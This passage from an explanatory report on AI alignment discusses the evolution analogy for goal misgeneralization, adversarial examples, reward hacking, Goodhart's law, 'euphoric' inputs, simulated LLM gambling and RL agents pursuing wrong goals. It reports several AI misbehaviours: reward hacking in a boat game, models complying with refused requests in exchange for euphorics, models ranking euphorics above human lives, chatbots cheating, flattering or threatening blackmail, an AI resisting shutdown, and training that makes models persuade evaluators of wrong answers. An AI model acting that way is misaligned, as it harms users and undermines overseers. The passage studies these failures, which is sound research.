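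Pope's essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) addressed the sudden growth in human abilities. Natural selection changes a species' genes slightly each generation. If a brain adjusts itself just twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years. In most animals nearly all of this learning is lost at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes.

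Pope concluded that human abilities grew suddenly because evolution had been wasting so much learning. AI developers do not run a learner for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to its design. He compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from the fact that its cars explode.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope himself describes two ways AI could improve very quickly, by doing AI research and by gathering its own training data, and that these are the mechanisms he says humans used. Pope had acknowledged a resemblance but expected a smaller jump, because AI has no comparable amount of wasted learning to put to use.

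Another critic argued that language models also learn at two levels. Training changes the weights over a long period, which resembles evolution. The finished model then adapts to the text of each conversation without changing its weights, which resembles learning within a very short lifetime. If so, developers have less direct control over this second kind of learning than Pope's comparison suggests, though they can still observe it and retrain the model.

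### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questioned the premise that evolution optimized people for fitness. His example was a breeder who wants pale moths. Suppose 100 moths each carry two copies of a colour gene, and 120 of the 200 copies are the pale version. The breeder keeps all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 of the 48 with one pale and one dark, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each moth kept passes on 100 copies, the results are as follows.

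| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder is selecting for paleness. The fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder favours it.

In nature, the favoured trait can change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria make a poison that kills their rivals, along with an antidote. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes the poison. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which makes the poison worth producing again. Sotala concluded that evolution selects for many different traits at different times, and that people still largely pursue what it selected them to pursue.

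He also thought writers on AI exaggerate how much contraception changed. Sexual desire was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to keep them alive. Foragers have long limited their families by means other than contraception. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. People have always weighed children against other things they value. An AI trained for one constant purpose would not have these competing desires, so Sotala thought evolution might even be weak evidence that the AI's good behaviour would last.

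Critics replied that objectives also shift in reinforcement learning. When a program learns Go by playing against itself, a tactic may win early in training and stop working once the program's opponents improve. Sotala answered that the program is still rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are selected first for a trait and then against it. But the moths can be described in the same way as the Go program, because selection favoured whichever colour helped a moth survive, and soot changed which colour that was.

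If survival and reproduction count as a constant target in this sense, evolution selected for one target for a very long time and still produced people who do not aim at it. A chatbot's training target is not so constant, because developers usually train it first to predict text and then to produce answers that people or other programs rate highly.

### Numbers of people and love of children

Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are a success by the standard of evolutionary fitness. There are more than 8 billion humans, far more than any other ape. Cannell thought it irrelevant that some individuals have no children, because evolution works by trying many imperfect variants and success should be measured across the species. If powerful brains had been badly misaligned with fitness, the species should have declined as its brains improved.

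*Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* accepts that human drives have been good enough to produce billions of people, but asks whether they would still work in surroundings much less like the ancestral environment. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, added that human history so far fits many possible targets equally well, such as making copies of physical DNA molecules or making copies of the information in DNA, in any form. If people someday moved their minds into computers and kept their genomes only as files, they would fail completely by the first standard but might do very well by the second.

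Cannell replied that speculation about the future is not evidence. That is fair, but it also limits what his own evidence can show, because a good record so far is compatible with several goals that would lead to different behaviour later. The same is true of an AI's record.

In 2022, Soares discussed a related objection, that people care about their children and so come close to caring about fitness. He asked whether parents would love their children less if the children replaced their DNA with something else. He also imagined an offer to kill a person and use their atoms to build a machine that spreads their genes as efficiently as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Most people would be horrified, which suggests that they love their children for reasons that do not depend on genes.

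Soares also argued that small differences between an AI's values and ours would grow as the AI optimized harder, because the best option by one standard is often an extreme case. To see when this is dangerous, suppose an AI ranks plans by a score that has a correlation of 0.9 with their value to people, and that both the score and the value follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

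| Plans to choose from | Average score of the top plan | Its average value to people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

The gap triples, but people are much better off when there are more plans to choose from. If the score is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, however, the top plan among a million will usually rank first because of an error, and may be no better for people than a plan chosen at random. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on how large the rare errors are, and we can't learn that from human love of children.

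### Deliberate breeding

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thought animal breeding a better comparison, because developers deliberately shape what they train. If people had been bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, he expected that they would quite likely have both traits, at least across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might break down only far beyond that range. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, makes the related point that a breeder controls the animals' environment, much as developers choose the text a model learns from. (Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.)

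A member of staff at Soares's institute replied with the example of a tiger's fur. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, because deer cannot easily tell orange from green, but the fur is still bright orange to humans. Developers may likewise select for good behaviour on the measures they have, while something they do not measure goes badly wrong. Dog breeders, for example, selected for flat faces in pugs and bulldogs and also gave them breathing problems.

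Davis's dialogue includes failures in which the selected animals harmed others. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia answers that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about what is being selected. Later work on hens supports her, though breeders had to see the aggression before they could correct it. When the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of hens by their combined results, far fewer hens died and egg production rose.

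Simplicia also thinks training gives much finer control than breeding. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but developers can show a network billions of examples of what it should produce. Doomimir replies that a survivable future might require developers to specify 100 bits of an AI's goals correctly, which is like picking the right option out of about $10^{30}$. He thinks making chatbots behave more like people might supply only a few of those bits. He doesn't derive the 100-bit figure, so his conclusion depends on a guess.

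A similar disagreement concerns how many different networks could pass the same tests. The institute's staff member argued that very few of them would have the goals their developers intended. Davis objected that training favours simple solutions rather than picking from these networks at random. For example, researchers found that a network trained on a form of arithmetic had learned a general method for doing it. The outcome then depends on whether the simplest solution that passes is one the developers would want, which it was not for the coin agent.

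The main limit of the breeding comparison may be that an AI is harder to test than a dog. A breeder can watch a dog in almost any situation it will ever face, but nobody can safely find out what an AI would do if it were able to seize power, because a realistic test would have to give it that ability. A ruler who doubts a general's loyalty faces a similar problem. The ruler can hand over one battalion at a time or stage a fake opportunity for a coup, but the general may behave well while commanding only one battalion and may recognize that the opportunity is fake.

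### Learning within a lifetime

Pope and others preferred to compare training with what a brain learns in one lifetime. Both processes adjust the connections that produce behaviour, while natural selection can adjust only the genes that build the brain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that this makes the results of training much more predictable than those of natural selection. Someone raised in a culture that regards lending money at interest as immoral, for example, will very probably think so too.

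The example also shows how such a lesson can fail. Medieval Christian merchants grew up with this prohibition, yet some concealed interest in currency exchange contracts. They may have sincerely believed that charging interest was wrong, but the lesson did not reliably stop them from collecting it.

Byrnes did not find the comparison with evolution useful either, but he thought learning within a lifetime raises a similar worry. He imagined an intelligent designer, Ev, who creates people 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful learning system and sensible rewards, such as pleasure from sugar and an aversion to injury. She tests her design on the savannah, makes some corrections, and then leaves them alone.

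Much of what people now do would have been hard to predict from the rewards evolution gave them. They explore imaginary worlds in video games while sitting indoors, worry about walking under ladders, and take drugs to suppress the hunger they evolved to feel. The rewards worked as they had evolved to, but people then learned new things and invented new options.

The story is most relevant to an AI that keeps learning and acts for a long time without supervision. Pope's reply to the ice cream example also applies, because Ev could have prevented many of these surprises by watching and adjusting the rewards. Byrnes assumed she would stop doing so because he expected some AI systems to eventually act without detailed human knowledge or approval.

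The three comparisons differ in several ways that matter for AI.

| Process | What is selected | What is learned | How much feedback | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Nothing directly, but genes build a brain that can learn | Very little: survival and number of offspring | Nobody |
| Deliberate breeding | Genes, through the animals a breeder picks | Nothing directly, as in natural selection | One choice per animal, on traits the breeder can observe | The breeder |
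| Learning within a lifetime | Connections in one brain | Habits, tastes, skills and values | Almost continuous | Partly parents and teachers, partly the learner, with rewards largely set by genes |
| Training a network | The network's weights | Skills, and any goals that come with them | Up to billions of scored examples | The developers, who choose the data and rewards |

Training resembles breeding in that people control it, and it resembles learning within a lifetime in what changes and how much feedback there is. It has least in common with natural selection, though all four processes strengthen whatever did well by some standard, regardless of why.

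### Criticism of the book

The philosopher William MacAskill thought evolution was a fine way to explain to general readers that training does not automatically produce the intended goal in new conditions, but a poor guide to how hard alignment is. Developers are trying to make AI that behaves well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution had no such aim for the creatures it produced. Developers can test a system in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train against a desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

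Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out most of the argument. As Gillen read it, the book uses evolution only to show that the relationship between a single round of training and the preferences it produces is complicated. Its pessimism depends on further premises (the sixth item in the list above): that some problems are hard to detect or correct, and that the worst ones appear late. MacAskill's points about testing and inspection are relevant to those premises, but Gillen answered that the odd behaviour of existing chatbots shows that current methods of finding and fixing problems do not work well enough.

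Other readers doubted that many people would understand the book as Gillen did. But his reading makes it easier to see why evidence that developers can find hidden goals before releasing a system would weaken the argument, even if evolution were a perfect comparison.

Hanson thought the argument proves too much. Human descendants will also change through selection and learning, in ways we cannot predict, and they will be more powerful than we are. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to want worthless things and to kill anyone weaker. One reply was that people who value happiness can deliberately raise children who value it too, just as an engineer can change a car engine's blueprint without ruining it, even though random changes would. This reply works only if people have much more control over their descendants' values than developers have over an AI's. Hanson doubts that, because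 he thinks culture can change human desires a great deal.

Barnett and colleagues mainly objected that the theory makes no predictions that anyone could test before it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI systems cheating, flattering users or threatening blackmail as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human-like drives at least as well. One reader observed that human-like drives are not reassuring either, since a selfish person with superhuman abilities could be extremely dangerous. The disagreement over how alien these systems are may therefore matter less to outsiders than both sides assumed.

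### The weak form of the argument

By 2026 some critics wanted to drop the comparison altogether. One argued in an essay that year that it might have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but that researchers can now study how trained networks behave in new conditions. Similarly, someone with detailed information about a particular war would not estimate its casualties from the average of all wars. The critic had no better analogy and thought people should learn about AI directly, just as they have to learn how rockets move in space without relying on how things move on Earth.

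In an earlier debate, people disagreed about whether evolution helps to predict anything about neural networks apart from disaster. Defenders of the comparison pointed out that species, like networks, can become so specialized that they fail elsewhere, and that both species and networks have weaknesses an adversary can exploit. A critic replied that such parallels are easy to find after the fact, and that studying the brain has been more useful. Brain research inspired image-processing networks and a method of learning from stored experiences, and the critic knew of no comparable advance from studying evolution.

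Sotala separated a strong form of the argument from a weak one. The strong form is that human evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable in new conditions. The weak form is that a behaviour continues once it exists, whatever the process that created it was selecting for, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Sotala accepted the weak form, and the 2026 essay also accepted that a selected agent's goals can differ from the standard it was selected by.

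One of Sotala's critics thought the weak form was enough to justify serious concern, because old drives can lead to entirely new actions. People had always feared death and cared about others, but for most of history they could not eradicate a disease. Then they eliminated smallpox. Sotala replied that people in the past would have understood and admired this. The critic was more worried about an AI that had never cared about people and pleased them only because they could switch it off. The weak form allows for such an AI but gives no indication of how likely it is.

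A single clear case is enough to establish the weak form, and human evolution provides one. The coin agent provides another, and as a real trained network it avoids most of the objections to the evolution comparison. But Byrnes noted that some people dismiss the coin agent as too simple to understand what its designers wanted. That objection doesn't apply to humans, who discovered natural selection and understand what fitness is, but still do not make it their goal.

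## Exaggerated inputs and compulsive choices in trained networks, from 2013

The coin agent followed a cue that had stopped working, but nobody had exaggerated the cue. Researchers have also built artificial inputs that push networks to extreme responses, much as Baerends did with gulls. More recently, they have looked for addiction-like behaviour in language models.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the best-known one a year later. Their network put the probability that a photograph of a panda showed a panda at 58 per cent. After they added a faint pattern that looks like static, the network put the probability that the photograph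 showed a gibbon at 99 per cent.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many tiny effects. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the image:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Moving every number by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score increases it by $\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$. For an image of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with weights that are all 0.01 in size, moving each number by 0.005 raises the score by 7.5. That change is about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the odds of "gibbon" are multiplied by about 1,800. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only 0.02. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail on deliberately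 chosen noise. Real networks are more complicated than simple sums, but they respond to small changes enough like one for the method to work.

Ethologists proposed that the effects of a stimulus's separate features add up to determine an animal's response. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that many weak, irrelevant cues in a language model's prompt, such as which animals a list mentions, add up in roughly the same way and can together turn an almost certain "no" into an almost certain "yes".

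The altered panda is a poor match for a giant egg, because people can see what is exaggerated about the egg but can't see what changed in the panda. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced a closer match in 2014. They evolved images by keeping whichever variants raised a network's confidence in a chosen category. Many of the results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, although the network often classified them with more than 99 per cent confidence. The "school bus" was a set of yellow and black stripes. Some images repeated one feature of the category many times, and removing a few of the repeats often lowered the network's confidence. This looks like peak shift. The network had learned only the features that separate school buses from other things, and nothing in its training penalized an image for exaggerating them.

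In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the invisible patterns in adversarial examples carry real information. They altered photographs until a network misread them, such as by taking a dog for a cat, and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. Then they trained a new network on only these mislabelled pictures. It did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned something about cats from pictures that, to a person, show dogs. In this report's terms, the first network had been following cues that worked in its training conditions and that people cannot see.

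An adversarial example normally just makes a network fail at its task, but it could also put people at risk. In 2017 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck a few black and white rectangles on a stop sign, and a network read it as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. They tested the network by itself, but in a car that relied on it, the mistake could have injured the passengers or anyone crossing the road.

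### Goodhart's law

A network can also produce the exaggeration itself if training rewards it. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it with the game's points. People who play it try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

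The circling looks compulsive, rather like the lever-pressing of Routtenberg and Lindy's rats. Unlike a starving rat, which gives up food it needs, the boat gave up nothing that its training had rewarded. This is reward hacking, and it failed only the designers, who had wanted a boat that could race.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Points were a fair guide to racing skill among people who were trying to win the race.

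In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this happens in language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement. Asking people about every answer would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller proxies on those scores, then used each proxy to improve a language model's answers.

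The simplest way to do this is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. As $n$ grows, the proxy's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. The true quality rises at first and then falls, following

$$\text{gain in true quality} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, $\alpha$ is how much the first steps help, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors offset that gain. The curve below uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, round numbers chosen for illustration.

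| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The answer the proxy picks from a hundred is better than the one it picks from a million, because a wider search increasingly finds answers that the proxy badly overrates. Reinforcement learning produced a broadly similar pattern, and larger proxies with more training data did better. In the earlier example of an AI that ranks plans by an imperfect score, more choice always helped because the errors followed a bell curve.

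This result is perhaps the closest in this section to peak shift. The proxy learned to tell better answers from worse ones within a certain range, and responds even more strongly to some answers outside it. The proxy corresponds to the gull in Baerends's experiments, and the language model to an experimenter who keeps making the eggs bigger.

Later work has found partial remedies. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several proxies and used the lowest score any of them gave, which removed most of the decline in their tests. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of proxies help less than one might hope, because the proxies tend to make the same mistakes. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that training methods without a separate reward model also have the problem. Another common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving far from its original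 behaviour. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors, although the reward models they examined did not seem to make such errors.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, task performance suffered. People who rely on a model's answers can also be harmed. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval made a model better at convincing people but no better at the task, so evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers more often.

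### Inputs that language models prefer

The most direct search for a supernormal stimulus in language models is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues at that non-profit organization. They studied 56 models. They put pairs of conversations into a model's prompt, as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The model had to pick one. From many such choices they worked out an average score $\mu$ for each experience and a spread $\sigma$, on the assumption that

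$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an average score of 1.32 for creative work and 0.70 for debugging code. If both had a spread of 0.5, it would pick the creative work about 81 per cent of the time. Its highest score, 2.30, was for conversations in which a user shared good personal news. The lowest, −1.63, was for attempts to talk it out of its safety rules, which ranked below conversations with a user in crisis.

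The researchers then optimized inputs to win these comparisons, and called the results euphorics. For text, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write passages that would win a second comparison. One passage for the model Qwen 2.5 72B describes sunlight through leaves, new bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. For images, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted every pixel to raise the model's preference, which is the method behind adversarial examples. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, follows one such image for a version of Qwen that accepts pictures. The image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 of 500 steps, and levelled off near 4.5. The finished images look like coloured static to people, but the models describe kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces and a woman holding a laughing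 baby.

These inputs were designed to be chosen, but they also affected other behaviour. Models that saw euphoric images rated their own happiness at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3, and wrote more cheerfully. The share of test conversations that came out as positive rose from 79 to 96 per cent. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so the images had not simply confused them. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that the models also became less likely to end a conversation when they had the option. Ren and colleagues had optimized only one measure, but several others moved with it, and they take this as a sign of one underlying quantity.

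One model, given 30 images and 644 written descriptions of events to rank together, placed the euphoric images above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer. In some contrived choices, models picked a euphoric text over saving a human life. The researchers also made the opposite kind of input, which they call dysphorics. The Center for AI Safety reports that some models ranked these as worse than large-scale nuclear war, and it discourages further work on them in case AI systems turn out to have welfare.

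These choices were hypothetical, and a ranking of sentences is weak evidence of how an agent would treat real people. The choices are also far from the training distribution, since no developer trains a chatbot to weigh a picture of static against a stranger's survival. But they do show that the preferences have no sensible upper limit, like an oystercatcher's preference for large eggs. If a system had the power to act on such a ranking and did so, outsiders would be harmed.

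### A repeated choice

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models would seek the images out. They offered a model four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to attractive natural images, one to unattractive natural images and one to dysphoric images. The model had to try each option once, and then chose freely for the rest of the 100 rounds. Three versions of Qwen picked the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

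In a further test, models complied somewhat more often with requests they would normally refuse when promised more exposure to a euphoric. The effect was small, usually a few percentage points, but in this case it could harm the people the refusals are meant to protect.

Gioino describes the repeated choices as human-like addiction, which goes too far. Someone who orders their favourite ice cream 80 times out of 100 is not addicted to it. The models did not have to give anything up to get the images, and the test was designed so that the alternatives were images they ranked lower. Evidence of addiction would be a model making sacrifices to get the image, or a preference that grew with exposure, as the value of a drug does in Redish's model, but the test measured neither. The models' weights did not change during the test, so anything they learned lasted only as long as the prompt. The test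 adds the finding that a model can learn from experience which option leads to its preferred input, and then keep choosing it.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews this study and two others and argues that the evidence does not yet show anything that works like pleasure. Instead, a model might have preferences without pleasant states, judge what is good, or play a character who has feelings. Asking which experience made it happier may prompt the model to play such a character. A model might also end unpleasant conversations because it has learned which topics are inappropriate. Williams adds that the researchers did not test any action that could get a model more of a good experience. This claim seems too strong given the repeated choices, though these involved artificial images rather than ordinary conversations.

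Ren and colleagues could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity almost as well as from its choices. Williams points out that they did not alter this activity to see whether the choices would change. Gilg and colleagues ran that kind of test on choices between tasks. Strengthening the relevant pattern of activity could make one model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided, but the same method had no effect in a larger model.

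Imitation of human writing probably explains much of the result for text. People write about warm bread and a loved one's hand when they describe being happy, and language models learn from such descriptions. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is unclear whether a model is expressing its own feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Responding to the suspicion of mimicry, Ren said that models also show habits no laboratory is known to train, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. But people often express impatience in writing too, so a model could learn this habit without anyone intending it.

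The images are harder to explain as imitation, because no person has written about that kind of static. They look more like adversarial artefacts. An image made for one model has little or no effect on another, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the euphoric images may depend on quirks of a single model. Yet the models' descriptions of them are full of things that people also find appealing, which fits an exaggerated cue. An image can be both an adversarial artefact and an exaggerated cue, as the striped "school bus" was. *AI Wellbeing* does not claim that present systems are conscious, and neither explanation requires them to be.

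### Gambling

Gambling involves no drug or artificial image, so it is a useful test of whether compulsive choices can arise from a model's ordinary habits. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with 100 dollars. A bet won 30 per cent of the time and paid back three times the stake, so every dollar bet lost ten cents on average ($0.3 \times 3 - 1 = -0.1$), and the best policy was to stop at once. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was 10 dollars and 1,600 in which it could choose any amount from 5 to 100 dollars. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by stating the odds or asking the model to set itself a target.

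| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets (%) | Bankrupt when choosing its bets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 72.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 5.4 |

Part of this difference arises because a player who stakes 10 dollars at a time cannot go bankrupt quickly. So the researchers gave three of the models the same maximum bet in both kinds of game. One kind required the maximum every round, and the other allowed any amount up to it. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

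A further experiment with Llama traced the bankruptcies to the freedom to change the stake. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the stake was fixed at 70 dollars, 5 per cent when it could pick a stake once and had to keep it, and 85 per cent when it could pick a new stake every round. Raising the limit to the whole balance made no difference. The model often refused to bet or stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed, but kept playing for about 16 rounds when it could choose freely.

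The models also tended to bet more after losing, which clinicians call loss chasing. When the models could choose how much to bet, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58 per cent after a single loss. Some rise is automatic, because a 10-dollar bet is a larger share of 90 dollars than of 100, but the share rose by only 10 per cent when bets were fixed.

In a second game, the models chose each round whether to cash out or make one of three investments, all of which lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent, whereas telling it to maximize its reward made no difference. The models raised their targets during play in about half of the games in which they set one. The increase in bankruptcies came mainly from the four commercial models and was slight in Llama and Gemma.

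Lee and colleagues think that imitation explains little of this. They showed models an example game in which a player kept raising the stakes, and this increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. But this tests whether a model copies an example in its prompt. The models could also be imitating the many accounts of slot-machine players in their training data, which usually feature a gambler who chases losses, especially since the prompt set the game in a casino. An instruction to maximize expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed bets, which suggests that at least some of the models could play better than they did.

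The researchers examined the internal activity of Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public. From the activity just before a slot-machine bet, they could predict about 17 per cent of the variation in how boldly Gemma bet and about 11 per cent for Llama, after allowing for the balance and the round. That is too little to detect risky bets reliably. They then calculated the average difference in activity between bold and cautious bets. Adding this difference to the network's activity during play raised the bets, and removing that component lowered them. Adding the pattern that their predictor relied on had no such effect, so a pattern that predicts a risky bet does not necessarily cause it.

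This behaviour resembles addiction more in its outward signs than in its mechanism. Redish's simulated gambler learns from its wins but not its losses, whereas the language models learned nothing lasting from either, because every game began with the same weights. Lee and colleagues make the same point, and use "addiction-like" only for a pattern of behaviour. The models were also small or inexpensive, and newer systems have since overtaken them, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

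The games used imaginary money, so the only loss was a poor result on the task. If an agent traded this way with a client's savings, the client, not the agent, would lose the money, and the agent would keep trading the same way unless somebody retrained it.

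## Wrong goals or no consistent goal: how networks fail off distribution, from 2021

Outside its training distribution, an agent can lose its skills, keep them but pursue the wrong goal, or act too inconsistently for any goal to describe its behaviour. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar city might drive into a canal, deliver every parcel on time to the same wrong house, or take each parcel somewhere different. These failures can overlap, since a robot that cannot read street signs may also take each parcel somewhere different, but they endanger outsiders in different ways.

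### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

The coin agent kept its skills when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. They called this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, since it picked it up more often than an agent unable to see coins would have. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels removed much of the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

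A little variety helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, but the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key increased the reward. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

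The coin agent lacked even a consistent wrong goal. Its training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic had learned to value the end wall, and its estimates were highest next to it whether or not a coin was in view. The actor had learned to go right, so when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

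To call any of this a wrong goal, someone has to show that the agent is pursuing a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed table of reactions. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and

$$p_{\text{goal}}(\text{path}) > p_{\text{table}}(\text{path}),$$

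where each $p$ is the probability of the path under that explanation. They tried this on artificial paths across a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a walker had a goal if it always went to the target's old location, and 0.07 if it wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The calculation is impractical for large environments, and the answer depends on which reactions the table may contain. A table that included "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" might explain the coin agent just as well.

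Langosco and colleagues consider skilled failure the more dangerous kind, because the agent can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal. A very capable agent might prevent people from switching it off. This argument is about the worst case, since accidents can also kill many people. Still, making an agent's skills more reliable in new conditions without correcting its goal could make matters worse.

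### How often training has to reveal the difference

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many training levels must separate the right goal from the wrong one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of levels that do so, and suppose an agent can lose at most 1 unit of reward in a level. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training accepts any agent whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it can accept this one whenever

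$$\alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

For example, if the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Training that tolerates an average loss of 0.02 may never correct this behaviour.

In two of their three games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked for the coin agent therefore doesn't apply to every game.

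Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best reward available in a level and the reward the agent gets. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If an agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest when the cheese is away from the corner, so it soon gets many such levels. The best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 revealed the difference, but it required the highest possible score in each level. With a rougher estimate of that score, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

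The remedy also requires designers who can create the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. For turtles, someone would have had to put bright lamps behind ancestral beaches and breed from the hatchlings that still found the sea.

### Wrong goals can be orderly

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents off distribution mostly chose consistently between objects they had never seen together. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained 96 of them a second time with either the same goal object or a different one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

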